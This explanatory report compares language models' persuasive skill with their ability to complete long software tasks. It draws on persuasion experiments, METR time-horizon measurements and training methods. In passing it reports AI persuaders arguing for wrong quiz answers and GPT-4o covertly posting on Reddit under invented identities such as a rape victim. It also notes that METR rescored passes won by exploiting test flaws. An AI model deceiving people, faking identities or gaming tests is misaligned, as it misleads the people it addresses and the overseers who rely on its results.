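# Why language model training favors persuasive skill over autonomous competence

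## What does it mean for training to favor persuasion over autonomous work?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train such models on very large collections of writing, then train them further to answer questions and, more recently, to carry out work with software tools. By the mid-2020s, models could change people's opinions in conversation about as well as other people could, and soon better, but they still failed at many jobs that required hours of independent work. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes an October 2023 post in which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that superhuman persuasion would arrive well before superhuman general intelligence. Several explanations for why persuasion came first point to how developers train the models.

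Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is more persuasive than champion debaters but unreliable at day-long programming jobs. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had it and several other models argue with strangers about British policy questions in typed chats with a median length of 14 minutes. On average, the models moved agreement with the policy by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, more than champion debaters did, and Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time at software tasks of about 12 hours. The estimate is loose, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but it suggests that the model has roughly even odds of completing, without help, a programming job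 that would take a skilled engineer a full day.

### Persuasion and autonomous competence

Persuasion here means changing what a person believes, prefers or does through communication. In most experiments, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk with the persuader, and rate it again, while a control group has a conversation about something else. The persuasive effect is the average shift in the first group minus the average shift in the control group, in percentage points. If ratings rise by 15 points after the persuasive conversation and by 1 point after the control conversation, the effect is 14 points. This measures skill with an audience that has already agreed to listen, and Tadepalli argues that real campaigns rarely reach such an audience.

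Informing is easy to confuse with persuasion, but it aims to give the listener accurate beliefs, whatever position they then take. The two overlap heavily in practice. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, instructed their models to persuade by supplying information, but their measure of persuasion did not take accuracy into account. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. These are correlations over a small set of conditions, but they fit another finding that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with attitude change.

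Deceiving means leading someone to a false belief with statements that the speaker has reason to think false or misleading. An honest advocate can persuade people without deceiving them, and a lie deceives only if someone believes it. A false claim in a transcript does not prove deception, because the model may have made a mistake. Listeners are also poor judges of deception. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

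Persuading people is also different from pleasing them. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. This leaves the listener's opinion unchanged or hardens it, which doesn't count as success in a persuasion experiment. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with a model, which could hardly have happened if the model had just agreed with them.

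Autonomous competence is the ability to finish a task with many steps, using tools, without human help. A language model only produces text, so the ability belongs to an agent, which is a model run in a loop where it acts through tools, sees the result and acts again. A coding agent might open a file, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try something else. The steps have to depend on one another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

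The usual measure of autonomous competence is a model's time horizon. A model with a 12-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 12 hours. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the model works, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR warns that its tasks are mostly software problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so they are more clearly defined and easier to score than most paid work.

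A single job can require an agent to both persuade people and work autonomously, such as running a fundraising drive for a month. A fourteen-minute chat tests only the agent's ability to persuade.

### How developers train a model

Pretraining comes first. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model receives a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity to be made small is the sum, over all positions in the text, of

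−log p(next token | text so far).

With natural logarithms, a token the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token it gave a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. The sum measures only how well the model predicted the text, not whether the passage was true or the continuation useful. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on the later stages of training, that a freshly pretrained model asked for the capital of France may reply with more quiz questions, because one quiz question usually follows another in its training data.

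All training after pretraining is called post-training. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers collect prompts with good responses, written by people or a stronger model, and train the model to predict those responses token by token, as in pretraining. The model is judged by how closely it matches the examples, so whoever wrote or chose them decided what counts as a good answer before training started.

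The examples may also be action traces, which are step-by-step records of someone doing a task. Verma fine-tuned a model on traces of people who searched the web, found the results inadequate and searched again with a better query. When given a real question, the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. It had learned the steps of the procedure but not when a second search was worthwhile.

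Preference optimization trains a model on comparisons between answers instead of on example answers. People see several answers to the same prompt and say which they like better. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network called a reward model learns to predict those choices. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A simpler method, direct preference optimization, has no reward model and trains on sets of three, which *WildTrace* (2026) describes as a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Both methods define success as approval, either from a person or from a network trained to predict people's preferences.

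OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, summarized in *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), show how much this stage can change a model. About 40 labelers, mostly English speakers, preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. Türkoğlu stresses that approval does not establish truth, but on tasks that supplied a source text, InstructGPT also added unsupported information less often than GPT-3, in 21% of cases compared with 41%.

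In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes complete attempts at a problem, and a program checks whether the final answer matches the correct one or the code passes its tests. In one common algorithm, the model attempts the same question several times, and training compares each attempt's score with the others. If two of eight attempts to repair a bug pass the tests, training makes the steps in those two more likely and the steps in the other six less likely. If all eight fail, their scores are the same, so the model learns nothing from them.

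Türkoğlu also describes an experiment by the Chinese company DeepSeek in which training with rule-based checks of answers and format raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. Flattery doesn't affect such checks, but they can measure the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the model's real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

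None of these standards explicitly includes persuasion. Only the verifiable reward measures whether a job got done, and only for jobs that a program can check. Preference optimization instead uses readers' judgments of text they have just read.

### Three readings of "favors"

The claim that training favors persuasion can mean that models reach human level at persuasion sooner than at autonomous work. The dates depend on which humans set the level. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) makes this dependence explicit by subtracting the human average from a model's score on a task and dividing by the human standard deviation, which puts different tasks on one scale. In the paper's worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual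 puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above in mathematics and 0.47 above in visual puzzles, so the gap between the two skills shrank from about three standard deviations to less than two in one model generation. Comparison with a different group of people would have given different figures for both models.

A second meaning is that a unit of training effort improves persuasion more than autonomous competence. This doesn't follow from models passing people at persuasion first, which might happen simply because most people are not very good at it. The ordinary crowd workers in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues moved opinions by only 4.7 percentage points. "Effort" also needs a unit. For GPT-3 and its InstructGPT successors, Türkoğlu reports 3,640 units of computation for pretraining, 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for the reinforcement learning that followed.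 Post-training was therefore less than 2% of the total computation, though counting the labelers' time would raise its share of the effort. The results are also measured in different units, percentage points for persuasion and hours for autonomous work. Any claim that persuasion takes less effort has to make them comparable, most naturally by measuring the effort needed to reach a given human level, and the answer again depends on which humans are chosen.

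The third meaning is that training rewards persuasion directly, even if the developer wanted only helpful answers. If raters give higher marks to whichever answer convinces them, right or wrong, preference optimization will make convincing answers more common. Barnes, in *Risks from AI persuasion*, expected training on naive customer feedback to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear. But a model can become more pleasing without getting better at changing minds, so evidence of flattery isn't enough to show that training rewards persuasion. A cleaner test would compare the persuasive effect of the same model before and after preference optimization. Direct rewards can also favor autonomous work, since a training score that depends on passing tests pushes the model toward finishing the task.

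### The order of arrival and its candidate explanations

The observation that persuasion came first applies to particular years, and agents have improved greatly since 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on several measures sped up around the 2024 release of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, though it cautions that tasks with hard-to-check answers may have gained less. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the rise had continued. Any explanation of why autonomous work lagged at first therefore has to be consistent with how quickly it improved afterward.

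The candidate explanations below could all be true, but they address different interpretations of the claim that training favors persuasion over autonomous work. For example, a shortage of action traces could make autonomous work hard to teach even if raters never rewarded persuasion.

- Researchers may compare models with ordinary people at persuasion and with specialists at autonomous work, which would make persuasion seem to arrive early.
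- Pretraining text may contain a great deal of argument and very few action traces.
- Predicting text well may require a model to learn how readers react to it.
- Human raters may prefer answers that convince them, whether or not the answers are correct.
- A persuasive message may be cheaper to grade than a long task, because a reader can respond to it within minutes.
- Errors may build up over a long task, whereas one weak sentence seldom ruins a persuasive message.
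- Moravec's paradox, the observation that high-level reasoning takes machines little computation compared with basic perception, may extend to the contrast between talking and acting.
- The real divide may run between short tasks and long ones, with persuasion ahead only because experiments test it in short conversations.

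## How persuasive are language models?

The best language models of 2026 are better than both professional canvassers and champion debaters at changing opinions in typed conversations. A year earlier, published comparisons found models and people roughly equal. The strongest evidence for the models' lead comes from a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, released in June 2026 and revised and retitled that November. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. The researchers preregistered each experiment, filing the design and planned analysis before collecting data, which limits the freedom to pick a flattering analysis afterward.

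### AI against skilled people

The first three experiments measured the opinions of participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Before and after a chat, each participant answered three questions about one of ten British policy positions, and the average of the three answers was their rating. Software randomly assigned each participant to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control chat, in which ChatGPT-4o discussed a neutral, non-political subject. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person. The chat lasted up to ten turns, and participants could leave after the second.

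The control chat helps separate persuasion from other causes of rating changes. People answer a repeated question a little differently, extreme answers tend to drift toward the middle, and a pleasant chat may leave someone more agreeable. These effects also occur in the control group, so comparing the groups removes them. The researchers compared the groups using a regression that predicts the second rating from the first rating, the policy issue, the type of persuader and the number of conversations the participant had already had. The regression also accounts for differences between individual persuaders, so that one skilled debater with many conversations doesn't make the whole group seem more persuasive than it is.

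The researchers tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They chose the instruction to persuade with information because that strategy had worked best in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, which also tested models post-trained for persuasion.

The researchers tried to make the human side as strong as possible. To find talented amateurs, they ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 Prolific workers competed over three weeks, and invited roughly the top tenth. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues, had three weeks' notice and averaged eight hours of paid research. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, had held a median of about 10,000 conversations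 in their careers, and earned £140 an hour. All three groups competed for a top prize of £1,000. Ordinary workers, who served as a baseline, could earn a £10 bonus.

| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect, in points | AI's lead, in points | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
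| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |

Each lead in the table compares a human group with the AI conversations from all three opinion experiments, where the average AI effect was just under 13 points. The average was 13.9 points in the first two experiments. The AI still leads when each group is compared only with the AI conversations from its own experiment, but the size of the lead changes. The debaters, for example, trailed by 6.0 points in that comparison instead of 4.6.

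To check whether any individuals beat the AI, the researchers also estimated an effect for each of the 275 people who took part as persuaders in the first two experiments. None had a higher estimate than the AI. The best, a debater, reached 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI. The AI also led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the position (8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement) than among those who already leaned toward it (3.7 points at the 75th), perhaps because the second group had less room to move. These estimates don't show whether debaters and canvassers are the right people to compare a model with.

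### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap from both sides, starting with the humans. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, see how much each one had persuaded the listener, and check what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Then they argued the same issues again for the same rewards.

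With coaching, the debaters' messages grew by 19%, and they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. The AI still led by 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.7).

Next the researchers held back the AI. In the first experiment the debaters had written 54 words per reply on average and taken about 95 seconds to do it. The AI had written 294 words in under a second. In a new condition, the AI had to keep to about 50 words and 90 seconds per reply. The delay was easy to impose, since software could simply hold each message back. Length was harder, because the models followed word limits loosely, some running over and others under. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

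target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the average length they wanted, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already finished. If the goal is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51. This controls the average length without fixing the length of any single message. The slowed AI ended up averaging 55 words and 92 seconds.

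At that pace, the AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). In the same experiment, the full-speed AI beat the slowed version by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5). Nearly all of the AI's advantage over the coached debaters, the best human group, depended on how much text it produced and how fast. The slowed AI may still have had a small edge over debaters without coaching, who trailed the full-speed AI by 6.0 points, but that comparison is less certain because it combines results from two experiments.

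The experiment doesn't show which part of throughput affects persuasion, because the slowed AI wrote less, wrote more slowly and supplied fewer facts. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. No participants received long replies slowly or short replies instantly, and either condition would have helped separate length from speed. Speed itself could matter, because a long message that arrives at once leaves the reader little time to think of objections.

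The researchers have some evidence for their preferred explanation, fact density, which is the number of checkable claims in a conversation. When they slowed the AI, participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only six or seven. In a statistical model that included both claims and words, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion. But the data fit several explanations of why claims would matter. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a given reader, or readers might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

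The coaching results suggest that fact density doesn't fully explain persuasiveness either. If 1.6 extra claims were a 54% increase, the coached debaters made four or five claims per conversation. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive, so each of the debaters' claims was, if anything, more effective. In an analysis of the full sample, humans were also 1.4 points more persuasive than the AI at an equal number of claims, though the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) includes zero.

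The chat software may also have exaggerated the difference in pace. It blocked copying and pasting to keep human persuaders from using AI-written text, and it stopped them from typing while they waited for an answer. A professional with a file of prepared replies could work considerably faster.

A model writes 294 words in a moment because of the hardware it runs on, a speed no debater could reach through training. An explanation based on training therefore only has to account for the quality of the writing, which was high enough for a model writing at human speed to tie with champion debaters who had practiced against it.

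### Asking for money

The fourth experiment tested whether the lead extends from opinions to behavior. Eighteen canvassers from the same fundraising firm, AppcoUK, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. After the chat, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI had instructions to describe concretely what individual donations achieve.

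Compared with the control chat, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence, about three times as much. The difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1) came partly from more people giving and partly from larger gifts. The sums were tiny, however, and participants were giving from a bonus the study paid them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research organization Forethought, objects that the paper overstates this result, because success with fractions of a pound may not carry over to real decisions about giving. The objection is fair, since the experiment shows that the AI can influence more than answers on a rating scale but provides little evidence about large or regular donations.

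### Why earlier studies found a tie

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared AI directly with human persuaders. It found no detectable difference in persuasiveness between them. The combined Hedges' g was 0.02, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples, so the AI's average was a fiftieth of a standard deviation above the human one.

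Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the variation between the results behind that average reflects real differences between the experiments, not chance. Their search ended in May 2025, and five of the twelve estimates are for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven came from experiments in which people read a single message and couldn't reply. When they analyzed model, format and subject together, the results favored the AI more in conversations than in single messages, by about half a standard deviation. But the analysis fitted five factors to twelve data points and ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, so it is weak evidence about why the results differed.

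Two of the seven studies used live conversation with models from before 2025, and both fit the idea that throughput matters. In the first, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another participant or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Each person defended an assigned side, and the researchers measured whether they moved toward their opponent's. In some debates the opponent received the participant's age, gender, education, politics and similar details. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds of a participant ending closer to their opponent's side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them (interval 26% to 161%). This means that when one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 about 64% of the time. Without the details, GPT-4's advantage was 22%, but the interval (−16% to 77%) includes no advantage.

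The study no longer supports the conclusion many readers drew from it, that personal data makes AI more persuasive. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported a calculation error in an *Author Correction*. The direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal details gives P = 0.07, not 0.04, so the difference falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The finding that GPT-4 with personal details beat human opponents still stands. The instructions limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and the human debaters wrote more than it did. Without personal details or an advantage in volume, GPT-4 roughly tied with ordinary people, much as the slowed AI later tied with trained ones.

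In the second study, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz for money while a persuader in a chat window pushed them toward one of two answers, sometimes the wrong one. Human persuaders could also earn money, through a bonus paid when the quiz taker chose their answer. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% with a human, a difference of 7.6 points (4.7 to 10.6).

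People taking the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right, so when a persuader argued for the truth, these percentages partly reflect answers people would have given anyway. The effect of persuasion is easier to see when the persuader was misleading people, whose accuracy fell to 62% with a human and 55% with Claude. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not clearly beat human persuaders overall.

Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14. Liu and colleagues analyzed the language, and the most likely source they found for Claude's lead was its more frequent use of words of total conviction, such as "completely" and "totally". After they adjusted for those words, length had no clear effect of its own. In Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, the AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders did, and adjusting for them did not shrink its lead. Confident phrasing may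 have helped Claude in the quiz, but it doesn't explain the larger lead of 2026.

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) also found a near tie, this time in formal debating. The study entered Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 100 Oxford-style debates of six turns each against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people judged each debate without knowing who had written what. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. Judges generally rated it above the humans for presentation, including clarity and confidence, and level with them on how convincing it was and the quality of its evidence. A judge can pick a winner without changing their own opinion, but the judges' views did tend to shift toward the side they had picked. The study appeared in May 2026 but tested an older model than those in the 2026 persuasion experiments, so its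 result is better read as a measure of earlier models.

The move from a tie to a clear lead has several possible causes. Models improved between GPT-3 and Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers also switched from single messages to conversations, stopped restricting the length of replies, and gave the models a strategy that earlier work had shown to be effective. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time against the same human persuaders, so the change may not be entirely a gain in the models' skill.

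### How long the effect lasts and where it applies

Most of the persuasive effect fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the opinion experiments rated the same policies five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead over them shrank to 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). Participants from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up. Still, an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what the researchers wanted to hear.

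Repeated contact might sustain the effect or weaken it. Each persuasive conversation in the 2026 experiments took place in a single session, but the quiz study offers limited evidence because its participants dealt with the same persuader ten times in a row. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the humans, and its lead shrank by roughly one point with every question, mainly when it argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, the rate at which they followed its advice fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Human persuaders did not lose trust in this way. This suggests that a model that misleads people may lose its advantage within minutes, though ten quiz questions are weak evidence about months of use.

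All of the conversations were in text, between strangers, and with paid participants. Voice, video and physical presence might help human persuaders more than they help AI, and a friend or family doctor has a standing that a stranger online lacks. People who sign up for surveys may also be more willing than others to read 300-word replies. Tadepalli finds little sign that AI persuades people outside such studies on the scale that the experiments would suggest. Linch weighs the same contrast and puts current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and holding attention as well as winning arguments.

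Laboratory conditions can also make models less persuasive. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o based on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Contractors paid by OpenAI to rate the model's written arguments placed it at about the 78th percentile of the forum's human writers. Researchers in Zurich later let the model post on the forum without telling its users, and it reached the 98th percentile at changing their minds. Its accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counselor. An ethics board would probably not approve those tactics for a controlled experiment, so controlled experiments can't measure how much they add.

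## How well do language models carry out long tasks on their own?

In November 2026, the best public language models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Kinniment and colleagues measured this for METR on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimated that the task length models can handle was doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, that length was about an hour. Models still do worse on work that can't be checked quickly and on tasks that employees give them at work.

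### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures each task's length by how long it takes people. Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions as the agent, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. This length therefore depends on who attempts the task. If nobody finished or attempted a task, a researcher estimates its length.

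An agent then attempts every task, usually six to eight times, and an automatic check marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Staff also look for passes that came from exploiting a flaw in the test, and rescore them where necessary. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success, p, from the task's length, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

For each model, METR picks the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. The formula gives one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve only describes this fall. One proposed explanation is a constant chance of failure in each minute of work.

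The same curve gives the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives

t = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a smaller fraction if β is lower. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum comments, gives METR's original estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a β of about 0.8.

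The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because success rates fall only gradually as tasks get longer. The time a task takes a person only roughly predicts how hard it is for a model, so agents fail some short tasks and complete some long ones. Failures on very easy tasks affect the curve especially strongly. In March 2026, METR refitted Claude Opus 4.6's results after changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine. No result had been made worse, so the drop came entirely from the changed shape of the curve.

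### The record since 2019

METR's estimates begin with GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds in 2019. GPT-3 reached nine seconds in 2020, and GPT-3.5 reached 36 seconds in 2022. The estimates for the models in the table come from the larger set of 228 tasks that METR adopted in January 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
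| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The figures for late 2025 are probably a little high. In March 2026 METR fixed a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and only the figure for Opus 4.6 includes the fix. The choice of tasks affects the figures more. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2.3 hours to 3.6 when METR changed the task set.

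*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. Progress has since been faster. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The November estimate of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between them. As a rough check, horizons rose from one hour to 27 hours in the 20 months between the two measurements, which is nearly five doublings, or about one every four months. The check can't be precise because the two measurements used different tasks.

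### Early failures, and the same tasks later

In early 2025, agents often wrote code that worked but wasn't ready to use. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. Human developers had already completed these tasks, so METR could run the developers' tests on the agent's code. The code often did its main job but needed more work before anyone could adopt it, because it lacked adequate tests, broke the project's formatting rules, or was poorly written. METR warns that the sample is too small for the exact numbers to be reliable. Still, the time-horizon tasks are scored automatically, and that scoring would have counted much of this code as a success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon therefore probably overstated how much useful work it could do alone.

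Later models did far better on some tasks that earlier models had mostly failed. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, failed every attempt at a task that required training a small chat model with reinforcement learning. Opus 4.6, released three months later, succeeded every time. On a task about fitting a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model's performance changes with its size or training, the success rate rose from 25% to 86%. Of the six public tasks that Opus 4.5 had not fully mastered, Opus 4.6 improved on five. Both models failed every attempt at the sixth.

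Because those tasks are public, Opus 4.6 might have seen them in training. METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained on them. METR guesses that Opus 4.6 happens to be good at optimization, which several of the tasks involve. But when METR left out all the public tasks, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to a little over seven, so a handful of tasks can account for hours of apparent progress.

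### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's records cover work that its researchers wanted done. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

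Agents' success depended more on the type of work than on its length. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models. Monitoring mostly means watching measurements and noticing problems, while serving code has to be correct, run fast, and fit into a large existing system.

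The improvement since March may partly reflect better delegation. The mix of tasks changed over those months, and researchers who learn what agents do well will give them more of that work. Requiring agents to work without help also lowers the figures considerably. In September, eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reported that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

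METR's formula can convert these results into a time horizon. With the two groups of tasks set at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, the formula gives a 50% horizon of roughly two hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Two data points are too few for a precise estimate, but the 50% horizon is less than a tenth of the 27 hours in METR's November report.

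Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success. He estimates that the horizon on real work is 16 minutes for OpenAI's models and nine minutes for Google's (reported in Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). He calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. He concludes that forecasters who rely on the chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice.

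He is right that the chart is a poor guide to ordinary work, but realism is not the only difference between the two kinds of measurement. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and its human completion times are for people new to the project. Much of the work at OpenAI depends on earlier conversations and existing code that a researcher already knows but an agent may not. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Some delegated tasks may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam addresses. OpenAI's success rates are the better evidence for predicting whether an agent will finish an employee's next job unaided, even though they come from a single company that sells the models.

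### Work that needs judgment

Kinniment and colleagues also gave models open-ended tasks that no program can score, including designing new tests of AI systems that METR's researchers could use in their own work. The staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review. Models had still improved at the task, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

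Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This tests judgment because a bad argument can be fluent and well organized, and no calculation will show that it is bad. In September, METR (2026) had already made a set of rated conceptual arguments one of the five tasks it used to test Opus 5.5 before release.

Newsroom America connects this weakness to training, since reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. For example, it may take months to find out whether a new research direction works. The results are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, since designing a good test could be difficult for other reasons. OpenAI's researchers described a similar weakness in interviews, criticizing the agents' research judgment and complaining about "AI slop". One of them also had "no confidence" that people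 would keep their advantage in ideas.

There are too few judgment tasks to measure how quickly models are improving at them. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are much harder to study, "and especially to quantify".

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR knows less about how long people take on longer tasks. Its January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November set are estimates too. A single human attempt at a 27-hour task takes more than three working days, and METR needs several successful attempts for a good average. Researchers' estimates are quicker to get but imprecise. METR calculated that about 80% of them fall within a factor of four of the true time, so a task listed as 20 hours could easily take eight.

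These errors affect the horizons more than the trend. If every human time were twice too long, every horizon would be too, but the time between doublings would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend could still be wrong if METR tended to recruit stronger people for harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test with the available data.

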